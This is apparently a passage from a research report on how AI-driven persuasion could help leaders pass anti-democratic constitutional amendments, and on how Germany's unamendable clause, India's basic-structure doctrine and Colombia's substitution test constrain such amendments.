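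There is more direct evidence that AI could raise turnout. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 14,779 British adults talked with AI models that urged them to sign real petitions under their own names. Signing rose by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, mostly among people who already supported the cause. Supplying facts about the issue changed opinions most but was the least effective way to get people to sign. Helping them plan the action or asking for small commitments first worked better. A party would therefore need different conversations with doubters and with its own supporters.

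Signing a petition online is easier than going to vote, and the results for voting are mixed. In the US experiment, Lin and colleagues found that participants rated their likelihood of voting about 2 points higher after a conversation favouring their own candidate than after one favouring the opponent. In Canada they found no clear effect overall, and in Poland they found an effect only among supporters of one of the two candidates.

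Small changes in turnout can still matter. If two camps are equally large and 60% of each votes, raising turnout in one camp to 61% lifts its share of the vote from 50% to 50.4%. A campaign using AI could do this by raising turnout by five points among a fifth of its supporters. Where a referendum needs a minimum turnout to be valid, mobilising supporters could also determine whether it reaches that minimum.

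### Pressing individual legislators

Amendments in the Czech Senate and in Benin failed by a handful of votes. A leader that close could succeed by persuading, frightening or bribing three legislators, without changing public opinion.

The persuasion experiments are a poor guide to whether AI can help a leader win legislators' votes. Legislators know the issues, belong to parties that can punish them, and usually hear arguments from people they have known for years. In the debater study, AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew less (7.0 points). Hackenburg and colleagues also caution that an advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. A chatbot's arguments alone would probably not win over a committed opponent of the amendment.

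Indirect pressure seems more promising for the leader. The petition experiments suggest that AI can get sympathetic citizens to act, so a government could use it to get real constituents to demand a Yes vote from the few legislators it needs. AI could also write thousands of different letters from constituents who do not exist, or search a legislator's public record, business dealings and leaked messages for something embarrassing. Blackmail and fake letters are old tactics, and AI would mainly reduce the labour they take. How much any of this would change votes is unknown, but it must depend heavily on whether the press, the police and the courts are still free to expose it.

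### What control of data and platforms changes

Governments hold tax, health, school and police records, but the experiments suggest that such data would do little to make a leader's arguments more persuasive. In the 77,000-person study, giving models personal information about the participants added only 0.43 points to the models' persuasive effect. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

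State data is more useful for deciding whom to contact. A phone number makes a conversation possible, and an address shows whether the voter lives in one of the ten districts that matter. Records can also help identify supporters who often don't vote, or officials and benefit recipients who might fear displeasing the government. The experiments don't show how people with that fear would respond, because no participant had anything to lose by disagreeing with the chatbot.

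A government that runs or can coerce a popular messaging service can both raise its own reach and cut the opposition's. Suppose each side reaches 20% of voters, so that their efforts cancel out. If the government triples its own reach to 60% and reduces the opposition's to 5%, it gains a net 1.8 points without any improvement in its AI. It could also keep warnings off the screen and contact the same voters repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues, writing about the debaters, leave open whether repeated conversations would stop the effect from fading. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's 2024 presidential election partly over suspicions of unequal exposure online.

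The companies that build AI systems can decide which positions their models will argue for. A company could use this power to keep a government from using the best commercial models for an amendment campaign, or to help a government whose leaders it favours. But a government that was refused could still get persuasive AI by giving a small open-source model extra training. Keeping the opposition's access to voters open would probably protect a referendum better than restricting the models.

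## Express unamendable clauses: Germany's Article 79(3)

Some amendments to the German constitution are unlawful no matter how many people support them or how a leader gathered that support. Article 79 of the constitution, which Germans call the Basic Law, sets the rules for amendment in three paragraphs. The first requires an amendment to change the text expressly. Under the Weimar constitution of 1919, two-thirds of parliament could pass a law that contradicted the constitution without changing its text, so the text became an unreliable guide to the law in force.

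Article 79(2) requires an amendment to win two-thirds of the members of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two-thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, where the governments of the sixteen states sit. Voters have no direct say. Each state government casts its votes as a block, and an amendment needs 46 of the 69. The four largest states together hold 24, just enough to stop one. State elections also fall on different dates, so a leader who won a national landslide with the help of AI would still have to win over state governments elected at other times, whereas Hungary's alliance needed a vote in only one chamber.

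The unamendable clause, Article 79(3), forbids amendments that affect the division of the federation into states, the principle that the states take part in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20.

### What no majority may touch

Article 1 guarantees human dignity, acknowledges human rights, and binds all three branches of government to the basic rights that follow it. Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state. It derives all public authority from the people, who exercise that authority through elections and through separate legislative, executive and judicial bodies. It also binds those bodies to the constitution and the law. Article 79(3) therefore protects the separation of powers, although this is missing from Suteu's list of subjects that drafters usually protect.

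The clause covers Articles 1 and 20 but not the articles between them, which contain most of the famous rights, such as free speech, assembly and property. Parliament may rewrite those rights. It may also redraw the map of the states, as long as Germany remains divided into states that take part in legislation.

The clause also does not protect the electoral system. Ordinary federal law provides for proportional representation, and the Federal Constitutional Court accepted in its 2009 judgment on the European Union's Treaty of Lisbon that presidential systems and first-past-the-post elections can also be democratic. A government with a simple majority could therefore try to introduce single-member districts, which can turn a modest lead in votes into two-thirds of the seats. The same judgment requires that the opposition have a real chance of coming to power, so the court could object to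 a map drawn to keep one party in office, but it would have much less reason to object to single-member districts themselves.

In other respects the clause protects more than democracy needs. *Eternity Clauses and Electoral Democracy* (2024), a book chapter by Suteu, discusses a 2017 case in which the court refused to ban the neo-Nazi party NPD. The court held that wanting a monarchy or a centralised state is not enough to justify banning a party, since free democracies can have either. A German party may therefore campaign for either one, even though the clause prevents any majority from lawfully enacting it.

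### What was and was not lawful in 1933

Article 79(3) is often explained as a response to a lawful Nazi seizure of power. Parts of the seizure did follow the rules. President Hindenburg had the authority to appoint Hitler chancellor in January 1933. The Enabling Act of March 1933 let the cabinet make laws without parliament, even laws that departed from the constitution. The Reichstag passed it through the amendment procedure by 444 votes to 94. The procedure required two-thirds of the deputies present, and 444 was more than two-thirds of all 647 seats.

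But the Nazis and their nationalist allies held only 340 of those seats. They needed votes from the Catholic Centre party and several smaller ones, whose deputies voted while armed stormtroopers were in the building. None of the 81 Communist deputies could attend, because the police had arrested them or were looking for them. The upper chamber, the Reichsrat, also consented, but by then Hitler's government had taken control of the states that sent its members. Under the Enabling Act, both chambers were to remain in existence. Within a year, the government had banned every party but the Nazis, held a new Reichstag election, and used a law passed by that Reichstag to abolish the Reichsrat.

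An unamendable clause would have made the Enabling Act void because of its content, regardless of the vote, but it would not have removed the stormtroopers. The Federal Constitutional Court describes the history more carefully than the common account does. It calls Article 79(3) a reaction to a "creeping or abrupt erosion" of a free democratic order, which covers both lawful and unlawful steps.

### How the court reads the clause

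The court first discussed whether a constitutional provision could be void in October 1951, weeks after it began work, in a dispute over merging three south-western states. It said that some principles are so elementary that they bind even the makers of a constitution, so a provision of the constitution could itself be invalid. This was a dictum, meaning that the decision did not depend on it. The court annulled a federal statute and left the Basic Law untouched.

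A test of Article 79(3) came after parliament amended Article 10, on the privacy of post and telephone calls, in 1968. The new text, reproduced in the European Court of Human Rights' later judgment *Klass and Others v. Germany*, applies to surveillance that protects the security of the state. It allows a statute to provide that the target never learns of the surveillance, and that bodies appointed by parliament review it instead of the courts. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's wiretapping judgment (1970), the state of Hesse argued that this violated human dignity, the right to legal protection and the separation of powers.

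The court upheld the amendment by five votes to three. The majority reasoned that parliament may modify a principle for good reasons in a special situation, provided that it respects the principle in general. It then read the amendment down, giving it a narrower meaning than its words suggest to keep it valid. Under this reading, the authorities had to inform the target once doing so would no longer endanger the purpose of the surveillance. The court struck down only a rule in the accompanying statute, because it ruled out notification even then.

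Geller, von Schlabrendorff and Rupp (1970) considered the amendment void in their dissent. They thought the amendment's wording was clear, and that a court reviewing its validity cannot give it a different meaning to uphold it. The wording of Article 79(3) also supports their view, since it forbids amendments that "affect" the principles it protects, and an amendment can affect a principle without abolishing it.

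The narrow reading nevertheless prevailed. In 1998 parliament amended Article 13 so that investigators could bug homes when they suspected especially serious crimes. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the amendment (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2004) and called Article 79(3) an exception that judges must construe narrowly. Parliament may restrict or even abolish a basic right if it leaves the principles of Articles 1 and 20 intact. The Basic Law separately bars statutes from touching the essential content of a right, but that rule does not apply to amendments. An amendment must still preserve the part of each right that human dignity requires.

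The court held that the state may never listen in on the innermost core of private life, however serious the crime, and it read this limit into the amendment. Investigators must stop listening if a conversation turns intimate, and must destroy the recording. The court also held parts of the implementing statute unconstitutional because it gave too little protection to conversations with close family and friends and covered offences that were not serious enough. Two judges, Jaeger and Hohmann-Dennhardt, dissented and would have annulled the amendment itself.

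The Lisbon case of 2009 concerned a transfer of powers to the European Union and related amendments to the Basic Law. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld both and objected only to a statute that gave the German parliament too little say in European decisions. But it also gave the fullest account of the clause so far. It said that the people, as makers of the constitution, have given their representatives no mandate to dispose of its identity, and that the court monitors whether they try. This is close to Roznai's view of the amending body as a trustee. The court added that nobody may weigh democracy against other interests, so a government could not defend abolishing democracy as necessary for security or efficiency.

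The judgment also affects who can bring a case. Any voter may complain that parliament has lost so much power that electing it has become pointless. The court rejected complaints based on the separation of powers alone, because the complainants had not shown a similar link to the right to vote. The federal government, any state government or a quarter of the Bundestag's members can bring other challenges. If a leader held two-thirds of the seats, the opposition would have a third at most, so at least three-quarters of a divided opposition might have to sign the same application, whereas one state government opposed to the leader could bring a challenge by itself.

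The court has never annulled an amendment under Article 79(3). It also upheld an amendment on expropriations in the former Soviet zone in 1991 and one restricting the right of asylum in 1996. This record provides little evidence of how the court would treat an autocrat, because every amendment so far has needed votes from rival parties in two chambers, and none would have abolished elections or the courts. The clause may have deterred German politicians from attempting this, or they may never have wanted to.

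Good reasons support the narrow reading. The Basic Law has roughly doubled in length since 1949. A court that annulled every amendment touching on democracy or the rule of law would have blocked much ordinary reform, and parliament could not have overruled it. The drawback is that a government can proceed by small changes that each leave the principle standing. In *Introduction*, which opens a 2019 journal issue on unamendability in Europe, Garlicki and Roznai doubt that reviewing amendments helps much against changes that do serious harm only in combination.

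### The court's own place in the constitution

The clause is only as useful as the court that enforces it, and until December 2024 an ordinary statute set much of the court's structure. In a 2019 fictional scenario by the journalist Maximilian Steinbeis, a new chancellor exploits this by using a simple majority to add a third senate (panel) to the court's existing two, filling it, and giving it all the cases against the government.

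After governments in Poland and Hungary disabled their constitutional courts, four German party groups jointly proposed a bill to protect Germany's. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Grundgesetzes (Artikel 93 und 94)* (2024) moved several rules about the court from statute into the Basic Law. Under these rules, the court has two senates of eight judges each, judges serve a single twelve-year term and retire at 68, and the court's decisions bind all other authorities.

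Hamenstädt reports in *Strengthening the Resilience of the German Federal Constitutional Court* that 600 of the 733 members voted for the bill and 69 against. The timing mattered because an election was due in February 2025, and a party hostile to the court might have won the third of the seats needed to block later amendments. The outgoing Bundestag used its two-thirds majority once more in March 2025, after that election.

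The new protection has two gaps. The first is that Article 79(3) does not list Articles 93 and 94, so the same two-thirds majority in both chambers that enacted the protection can repeal it. The bill's explanatory notes cite Article 79(3) as the reason a simple majority can no longer change these rules, but this seems to be a mistake for Article 79(2). The constitutional lawyer Heiko Sauer (2024), in *Sachverständige Stellungnahme*, an expert opinion for the Bundestag, also notes that parliament can amend the new articles again. A government with the votes could repeat Hungary's move by enlarging each senate from eight judges to twelve. The judges could reply that this affects the rule of law, but under their own narrow reading of Article 79(3), changing the number of judges hardly abandons a principle.

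A simple majority could exploit the other gap. Each chamber elects half of the judges in each senate by a two-thirds majority, which has forced the parties to agree on moderate candidates. But that rule remains in the statute, and Sauer points out that a governing majority could lower the threshold and then fill vacancies with its own people one by one. Parliament left the rule out of the Basic Law because a hostile third of members could use it to block appointments indefinitely. Sauer would have entrenched it anyway, along with a way to overcome such blockades.

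Parliament did create a way around them, though also by statute. If one chamber elects nobody within three months of receiving the court's suggestions, the other may fill the seat. This could backfire if a government lowered the threshold in the Bundestag while its allies among the states kept the Bundesrat from reaching two-thirds. The Bundestag majority could then elect the Bundesrat's judges as well.

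It might not even need them. When a senate splits four to four, the court cannot find a violation of the Basic Law, so the four judges whom the Bundestag elects would be enough to save an amendment. Judges serve twelve-year terms, so those four seats may take more than two parliaments to fall vacant, and a leader would have to keep winning elections in the meantime. Even small gains from AI persuasion could matter in those elections, because this route takes about half the seats in the Bundestag rather than two-thirds. That is an inference from the statute and the persuasion experiments, as neither the judgments nor the debate over the 2024 bill dealt with AI.

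### Replacing the Basic Law, and resisting its abolition

Article 146 provides that the Basic Law ceases to apply on the day when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. It prescribes no procedure, majority or minimum turnout. In the Lisbon judgment, the Federal Constitutional Court treated the article as confirming a right that existed before the constitution, and held that only the people, not parliament, can release Germany from the Basic Law. Joining a European federal state would require the people to make that decision. The court expressly left open whether the principles behind Article 79(3) would bind the people even then.

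A leader could exploit that silence by putting a new constitution to a referendum and calling it an exercise of Article 146. Opponents could argue that the constitution was not "freely adopted", as the article requires, especially if the government controlled the channels through which voters heard about the draft. No German court has decided how much manipulation would make an adoption unfree. The Lisbon judgment does at least let voters bring a constitutional complaint if parliament abandons the Basic Law while claiming only to amend it.

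Article 20(4) gives all Germans the right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. Parliament added it by amendment in 1968, so on Roznai's reasoning about such clauses, a later amendment could remove it. One of the Lisbon complainants relied on it, and the Federal Constitutional Court replied that resistance is a last resort, which nobody can invoke while asking a court for help. A civil servant who refused an autocrat's orders could plead this right in a later trial, but would have to decide alone, at the time of refusing, whether all other remedies were gone.

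### The test amendment under German law

The imaginary amendment let a president rule by decree and choose every judge. In Germany, the chancellor would be more likely to benefit, since the president's role is largely ceremonial. Winning a referendum would not affect the amendment's validity, because referendums have no part in the Article 79 procedure.

The power to rule by decree should fail even on the narrow reading. It has no limit on subject or duration and lets one person undo whatever parliament enacts, so it abandons the separation of powers rather than modifying it. It is also closer to the Enabling Act than anything the court has reviewed. Any voter could bring the case, because parliament would have lost the powers that make electing it worthwhile. A milder version might survive. If decrees were allowed only in an emergency, expired after six months and lapsed whenever parliament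 objected, the government could call them a modification for good reasons, as the court's majority did with surveillance in 1970.

The appointment of judges is a harder case. In many democracies the executive chooses judges, so a court that looked at this sentence alone might find that the principle survives. Judges could try to interpret the sentence narrowly, for example by holding that the president merely signs the appointments of candidates whom others have chosen. That technique worked fairly well for surveillance because the same court stayed in place to enforce its reading. But this amendment would decide who sits on the court, and judges appointed under it could restore the literal meaning a few years later. It would be much safer to follow the dissenters of 1970 and annul an amendment whose plain words violate the clause.

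## Implied limits: India's basic-structure doctrine

India's constitution of 1950 has no unamendable clause like Germany's Article 79(3) for judges to rely on when they review an amendment. Yet in *His Holiness Kesavananda Bharati Sripadagalavaru v. State of Kerala* (1973), known as Kesavananda, seven of the thirteen Supreme Court judges who heard the case held that Parliament's power to amend the constitution does not include altering its basic structure. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's government had the votes to pass almost any amendment, and its conflict with the court over the ruling lasted until 1980.

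### From land reform to the basic structure

Under Article 368, an amendment needs the votes of a majority of all members and two-thirds of those present and voting in each house of Parliament. Changes to some subjects, including the higher courts and Article 368 itself, also need the approval of at least half the state legislatures. The fundamental rights are not among these subjects, so Parliament can amend them without the states' approval.

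The early cases were about land. After independence, Indian governments broke up large estates, the owners sued under the right to property, and Parliament amended the constitution to protect the reforms. The owners then challenged the amendments, arguing that an amendment is a "law" under Article 13(2), which voids any law that takes away or abridges a fundamental right.

In *Shankari Prasad* (1951) the court unanimously rejected this argument, holding that "law" meant ordinary legislation. It upheld another amendment in *Sajjan Singh v. State of Rajasthan* (1964), but two of the five judges had doubts. Justice Hidayatullah found it hard to believe that the fundamental rights were the "play-things of a special majority". Justice Mudholkar asked whether changing a basic feature of the constitution counted as amending it or as rewriting part of it.

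The owners' argument finally won by six votes to five in *I. C. Golaknath v. State of Punjab* (1967). The majority left past amendments in force but held that Parliament could never again abridge a fundamental right. This rule protected property as firmly as free speech, but it did not protect the separation of powers because it covered only the chapter on rights.

In 1971 Gandhi's Congress party won 352 of 518 seats in the lower house, the Lok Sabha, with about 44% of the vote. It used this majority to reverse Golaknath. The 24th Amendment declared that Parliament could amend any provision "by way of addition, variation or repeal", and that Article 13 did not apply to amendments. The 25th limited the courts' power to review compensation for seized property. It also protected laws that served certain "directive principles" (the constitution's social and economic goals) from challenge under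 several fundamental rights. The 29th shielded two land reform acts of the state of Kerala.

Kesavananda Bharati, the head of a Hindu monastery in Kerala, was already suing over those acts. Tripathi, in *Tryst with the Constitution*, reports that the monastery held about 681 acres and eventually lost more than 400 of them. The government's lawyers defended the amendments by arguing that Parliament could do anything short of repealing the constitution, including replacing democracy with one-party rule.

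### The argument from the word "amend"

Chief Justice S. M. Sikri of the Supreme Court of India began with the word "amendment", which the constitution does not define. Other articles use longer phrases, such as "altered or repealed or amended", to grant a wide power. Article 368 originally used only "amendment", and the assembly that wrote the constitution had rejected a proposal to add "variation, addition, or repeal". Sikri inferred that "amendment" alone meant something narrower.

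The government's lawyers had also conceded that Parliament could not repeal the whole constitution and replace it with a new one, so both sides agreed that the word "amendment" had a limit and disagreed only about what the limit was. Sikri looked for it in the preamble, which promises a democratic republic, justice, liberty and equality. In his view, an amendment could change any article within that framework but could not destroy the framework.

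Sikri also doubted that constitutional amendments in India were the people's own acts to the same degree as those in the United States. Congress can propose an amendment, but three-quarters of the states must ratify it, so one can fairly call the result an act of the people. India's federal legislature can change most of the constitution by itself.

An obvious weakness of the linguistic argument is that the 24th Amendment had already inserted the missing words by the time the court ruled, and all thirteen judges upheld the amendment. Justice Jaganmohan Reddy answered that Parliament could not widen its amending power by amending the article that granted it.

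Seven judges held that Parliament could not alter the basic structure, and seven held that the amending power had no "inherent or implied limitations". Justice H. R. Khanna was the only judge who held both. In his view, an amended constitution must still be the same constitution, so a change that destroys its basic structure is not an amendment. The limit therefore comes from the meaning of "amendment", and judges do not need to imply one. The distinction makes little practical difference, because a judge must still decide which parts are basic.

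The seven judges gave five different answers to that question. The summary below draws on Sikri's opinion and on *Minerva Mills Ltd. v. Union of India* (1980), in which the Supreme Court of India later reviewed the majority opinions.

| Judges | What an amendment may not destroy |
|---|---|
| Sikri | The constitution's supremacy, democratic and republican government, secularism, federalism, the separation of powers, and the core of the fundamental rights |
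| Shelat and Grover | The constitution's identity, including the balance between fundamental rights and directive principles |
| Hegde and Mukherjea | The basic elements outlined in the preamble, including individual freedom |
| Jaganmohan Reddy | Essential elements reflected in the preamble, such as justice, free expression and equality |
| Khanna | The constitution's foundation and its "basic institutional pattern" |

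The government won most of the case. The court overruled Golaknath, allowed Parliament to curtail individual rights and upheld the protection of the Kerala land acts. It struck down only the part of the 25th Amendment that stopped judges from asking whether a law served its stated social goals. But the new doctrine extended to elections, courts and federalism, which Golaknath had left unprotected.

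### The struggle with Indira Gandhi

Sikri retired the same week. By custom the most senior remaining judge became chief justice. The government passed over the three most senior, Shelat, Hegde and Grover, who had all voted for the basic-structure doctrine, and appointed A. N. Ray, who had voted against it. The three resigned. The seniority rule was an unwritten custom, so the government could appoint an ally without amending anything.

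Raj Narain, who lost to Prime Minister Gandhi in the 1971 parliamentary election, challenged the result in court. In June 1975 a High Court annulled her election because of illegal campaign practices and barred her from elected office for six years. Less than two weeks later the president, acting on Gandhi's advice, declared an emergency. The police arrested opposition leaders and the government censored the press. The constitution already provided for emergencies, so there was again no amendment for a court to annul.

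The arrests also made amendments easier to pass. The two-thirds requirement counts only members present and voting, so every jailed opponent reduced the number of votes the government needed. In August, Parliament passed the 39th Amendment, which took disputes over the prime minister's election away from the ordinary courts and declared Gandhi's election valid regardless of any earlier court decision.

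Four of the five judges who heard Gandhi's appeal had rejected the basic-structure doctrine in 1973. But in Indira Nehru Gandhi v. Raj Narain (November 1975), the court treated the doctrine as binding and struck down the clause that validated her election. Khanna found that the clause violated the principle of free and fair elections. Justice Mathew thought it damaged an essential feature of democracy, and Justice Chandrachud thought it denied equality before the law. This is good evidence that a precedent can restrain judges who disagree with it, including a chief justice whom the government had specially chosen.

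But Gandhi stayed in office. Parliament had also changed the election statute retroactively, so that the conduct at issue was no longer an offence. The court upheld those changes and her election. Ordinary legislation achieved what the leader needed most, as it later did in Poland.

Days after the judgment, Ray assembled thirteen judges to reconsider Kesavananda. Khanna was the only member of the 1973 majority still on the court, while four of the dissenters remained. Nani Palkhivala, who had been Kesavananda Bharati's lawyer, argued that the court had no reason to reopen the question. After two days Ray dissolved the bench without a decision. The doctrine survived, though judging by how many judges from each side remained, it could easily have fallen.

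The Supreme Court's worst failure was its ruling in ADM Jabalpur in April 1976, which held by four votes to one that people jailed without trial could not ask the courts to review their detention during the emergency. Several High Courts had agreed to review such detentions. Ray and Chandrachud, who had both taken part in Raj Narain, were in the majority. Khanna dissented. In January 1977 the government passed him over for chief justice, and he resigned.

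Late in 1976, Parliament passed the 42nd Amendment, which added two clauses to Article 368. Clause (4) barred every court from questioning any amendment "on any ground". Clause (5) declared that there was "no limitation whatever" on Parliament's power to amend. Some laws were already protected from challenge under the rights to equality and basic freedoms, and another section extended that protection to laws serving any directive principle. These principles cover most social and economic policy, so a government could have claimed the protection for much of what it enacted.

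Gandhi then called an election for March 1977 and lost it to the Janata coalition. The new Parliament reversed much of the 42nd Amendment and made it harder to declare an emergency, but clauses (4) and (5) remained in the constitution. Gandhi returned to power in January 1980 with about two-thirds of the seats in the lower house.

### Can a limited power enlarge itself?

The Supreme Court struck down both clauses in Minerva Mills, announcing its order in May 1980 and its reasons in July. The company had challenged the 42nd Amendment along with the government's nationalisation of its textile mill. Chandrachud, by now chief justice, wrote for the majority that "the power to destroy is not a power to amend" and that someone who holds a limited power cannot use it to make that power unlimited.

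A company offers a simple example of this reasoning. If shareholders let the directors borrow up to a million rupees, the directors cannot use that permission to authorise themselves to borrow without limit. Applied to Parliament's power to amend the constitution, the argument assumes that the power was limited to begin with, which is the rule Kesavananda established by one vote. The dissenters of 1973 denied that limit, and the argument gives them no new reason to accept it.

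Article 368 also lists its own provisions among those that Parliament may change with the approval of the states, so the founders expected some changes to the amending power. A defender of Minerva Mills can plausibly reply that the founders meant only changes to the procedure, such as the size of the majority, though the text does not settle this.

The ban on judicial review was harder to defend. Clause (4) covered amendments "made or purporting to have been made" under Article 368. Read literally, it would have protected a supposed amendment that had never won two-thirds of the votes. Even someone who thinks Parliament may change anything by the correct procedure should want courts to check that Parliament followed it. The court itself objected on separation-of-powers grounds. It called the balance among the executive, legislature and judiciary a foundation of the constitution, and held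 that rights are worthless if people have no remedy when they are violated.

The Supreme Court of India also refused to uphold the section on directive principles by reading it narrowly. The majority reasoned that Parliament had clearly meant to grant a sweeping immunity and that judges should not make an amendment mean the opposite of what it says. The German court had done something close to this with a surveillance amendment in 1970, over three dissents.

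Justice Bhagwati dissented only on this section. He argued that fundamental rights mean little to people without food or work, so giving priority to laws that relieve poverty would strengthen the basic structure. The five judges applied the same doctrine but disagreed about whether the section damaged or improved the constitution.

### What the doctrine did and what the voters did

Voters, not the doctrine, removed Gandhi's government, and the Parliament they elected repealed most of the changes that government had made during the emergency. The doctrine could not stop the government from declaring the emergency, holding detainees or choosing its own chief justices, because none of these actions required a constitutional amendment. In the one case where the doctrine bore directly on whether Gandhi could stay in office, she won her appeal on other grounds.

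The election took place because Gandhi chose to hold it, apparently expecting to win, and not because of the doctrine or the court. Parliament had already postponed it, and the 42nd Amendment had extended the lower house's normal term from five years to six.

The doctrine did have some effect. In Raj Narain, the court held that Parliament could not simply declare the winner of a disputed election. In Minerva Mills, it struck down an unlimited amending power that voters had not managed to remove. Gandhi, who had introduced that power, was back in office with a large majority, but her government did not defy the ruling. However, the court had gained much of the confidence to rule this way from an election that showed Gandhi could lose. Chandrachud's votes suggest this, since he ruled against the detainees in 1976 but wrote the opinion against unlimited power in 1980.

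AI campaigning might not have kept Congress in office in 1977. Janata led by about seven percentage points, and the most favourable AI campaigns in the earlier illustrations shift the vote by two points, which would have cut that lead by four. In a closer election, such a campaign might have kept the government in office, and the judges would then have had to rule on the 42nd Amendment while the leader who introduced it was still in power. This inference from the Indian record and the persuasion experiments suggests that the doctrine is weakest when voters have not first defeated the leader.

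### Whether the judges invented the rule

There is strong evidence that the judges created the limit themselves. The constitution doesn't contain it, the court had unanimously found no such limit in 1951, and the 1973 majority could not agree on a list of the features it protects. Roznai's idea that the amending body is a trustee offers a justification for the limit, though a weaker one in India than in Germany.

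Landau (2013), in *Should the Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments Doctrine be Part of the Canon?*, explains that when judges in a democracy misread the constitution, elected politicians can normally correct them by amending it. A court that can also annul the amendment takes away that last resort. Landau adds that fundamental principles are vague enough for courts to stretch the doctrine to minor matters, and that the Indian experience suggests judges may use it to protect their own authority. The 2015 ruling that annulled an amendment on judicial appointments looks like an example of such self-protection.

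The alternative reading, that "amendment" has no limit of content, also has a drawback, which the government's lawyers stated openly in 1973. Under that reading, a party with 44% of the vote could lawfully have established one-party rule. Landau notes that when Hungary's government cut the Constitutional Court's jurisdiction, the court took the textual view and held that it had no power to discover unchangeable principles in the constitution.

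The best defence of the Indian doctrine is therefore practical. The two-thirds vote in Parliament was a weak safeguard because one party could win that many seats with a minority of the popular vote, and judges supplied a stronger one. That is a reason to want such a rule, but it does not show that the founders adopted it. This matters when a leader attacks the court, because Indian judges can point the public only to their own precedents, not to an explicit prohibition.

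### The doctrine in 2026

Those precedents have lasted more than fifty years, and courts in Bangladesh and Pakistan have developed their own doctrines. In 2007 the Supreme Court of India closed a loophole by holding that it could review laws Parliament had added to the Ninth Schedule, a constitutionally protected list, after the Kesavananda judgment. The headline of the Hindustan Times' *Fundamental rights do not depend on preferences of electoral majority* (2026) summarises a lecture Chief Justice Surya Kant gave on 2 December 2026.

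The 131st Amendment Bill, the most important attempt to amend the constitution in 2026, never reached the court. It would have expanded the Lok Sabha to 850 seats. According to Bar and Bench's *Constitution amendment bill to expand Lok Sabha strength to 850 fails*, it would also have lifted a long-standing freeze on the division of seats and allowed a new division based on updated census figures. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government tied these changes to a popular measure, reserving a third of the seats for women.

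The opposition rejected the link. Singh (2026), in *Why the Two-Thirds Mark Matters in Parliament*, reports that the vote on 17 April was 298 for and 230 against. With 528 members voting, the bill needed 352 votes, so it fell 54 short. According to Sen (2026), in *Women's Quota Bill Defeated in India Amid Row over Delimitation*, this was the first time a constitutional amendment had been blocked under Modi.

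The supermajority rule defeated the bill, and the basic-structure doctrine played no part. The doctrine might not have helped if the bill had passed. Opponents could have argued that a new division of seats would damage federalism by shifting power towards the faster-growing northern states, and the government could have answered that equal representation for equal numbers of people is an ordinary democratic principle. A court would have found it much harder to choose between these positions than to annul a declaration that the prime minister had won an election.

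The vote also shows what a leader using AI would have to achieve. Persuading 54 opponents to change sides would be hard for any campaign of letters, threats or arguments. But the rule counts only members present and voting, so abstentions help too. If 81 of the 230 opponents had stayed away, 149 would have remained, and the 298 votes in favor would have been exactly two-thirds of the total. The bill would still have met the separate requirement of more than half of all 543 members. Frightening or embarrassing legislators into missing a vote may be easier than winning their support.

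The other way to get the votes would be through an election. Singh notes that no single party has won a two-thirds majority in the Lok Sabha since 1984, when Congress took 414 seats. But India still uses the single-member districts that helped Congress win its majority in 1971.

### The test amendment under Indian law

India's president acts on the advice of the cabinet, so the hypothetical amendment would in practice let the prime minister rule by decree and choose judges. Its change to the higher courts would need the approval of half the state legislatures as well as a two-thirds vote in each house. As in Germany, winning a referendum would not affect the amendment's validity, because Article 368 does not provide for one.

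An independent Indian court would very probably strike down an amendment that allowed rule by decree. Sikri listed the separation of powers among the basic features, and the court in Minerva Mills relied on the balance among the three branches. A milder amendment would be harder to strike down, since the president can already issue temporary ordinances while Parliament is not in session. These lapse unless Parliament approves them after it reconvenes, and a government could gradually extend that period by amendment.

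The sentence on judges looks more familiar in India than in Germany, because the Indian constitution already has the president appoint the higher judges after consulting other judges. The amendment would remove that consultation. The 2015 ruling suggests that the Indian court would resist this more firmly than the German court might, and after Minerva Mills it would be unlikely to uphold the sentence by reading it to mean something it does not say.

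Bringing the case would be easy. A monk with a land dispute and the owners of a textile mill obtained the leading judgments, so challengers would not need the support of a quarter of Parliament or a state government. The greater risk is that the prime minister would change the court before proposing the amendment. In 1973 the government took only a few days to replace a chief justice from the majority with one who had dissented.

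## Amendment or replacement: the tests used in Colombia and Kenya

Justice Khanna's deciding opinion in Kesavananda rested on the difference between amending a constitution and replacing it. Colombia's Constitutional Court built its whole doctrine on this difference, and Kenya's courts argued about it for a year. Part of its appeal is that judges only have to find that a body permitted to amend the constitution has replaced it, without having to call any rule sacred.

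The line between amendment and replacement is hard to draw because a change's length is a poor guide to its importance. The test amendment is two sentences long and would end the separation of powers, while a government could rewrite fifty articles on public finance and leave the state much as it was. A series of changes can also add up to a new constitution although no single step replaced the old one, as may happen when a country lengthens the presidential term, then lets the president dismiss prosecutors, then shortens judges' terms. Many changes differ only in degree. Colombia's judges had to decide whether allowing a president a second term was an amendment and allowing a third was a replacement.

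### Colombia's substitution test

Colombia's 1991 constitution has no unamendable clause and is fairly easy to amend. Congress needs a simple majority in one session and an absolute majority (more than half of all members) in the next. Article 241 lets the Constitutional Court (Corte Constitucional) review amendments, but only for procedural errors.

In judgment C-551 of 2003, on a referendum that President Álvaro Uribe wanted to hold, the court found a way around this restriction. It reasoned that judges must ask whether a body had the power to act before they ask whether it followed the right steps, and that the power to reform the constitution does not include the power to repeal or replace it. *Limits and methodological criteria for the substitution of the Constitution doctrine* (Ramírez Cleves, 2025) quotes the court's extreme examples of a replacement: turning the democratic state into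 a totalitarian one, a dictatorship or a monarchy.

The 2003 judgment gave judges no method for less obvious cases. Ramírez Cleves traces the method to judgment C-970 of 2004, which the court refined a year later in C-1040. It works as a syllogism:

1. The judges name an element that defines the 1991 constitution.
2. They state what the amendment would put in its place.
3. They compare the two. If the new element is opposed to the old one, or so different that they are incompatible, the amendment is a replacement and therefore void.

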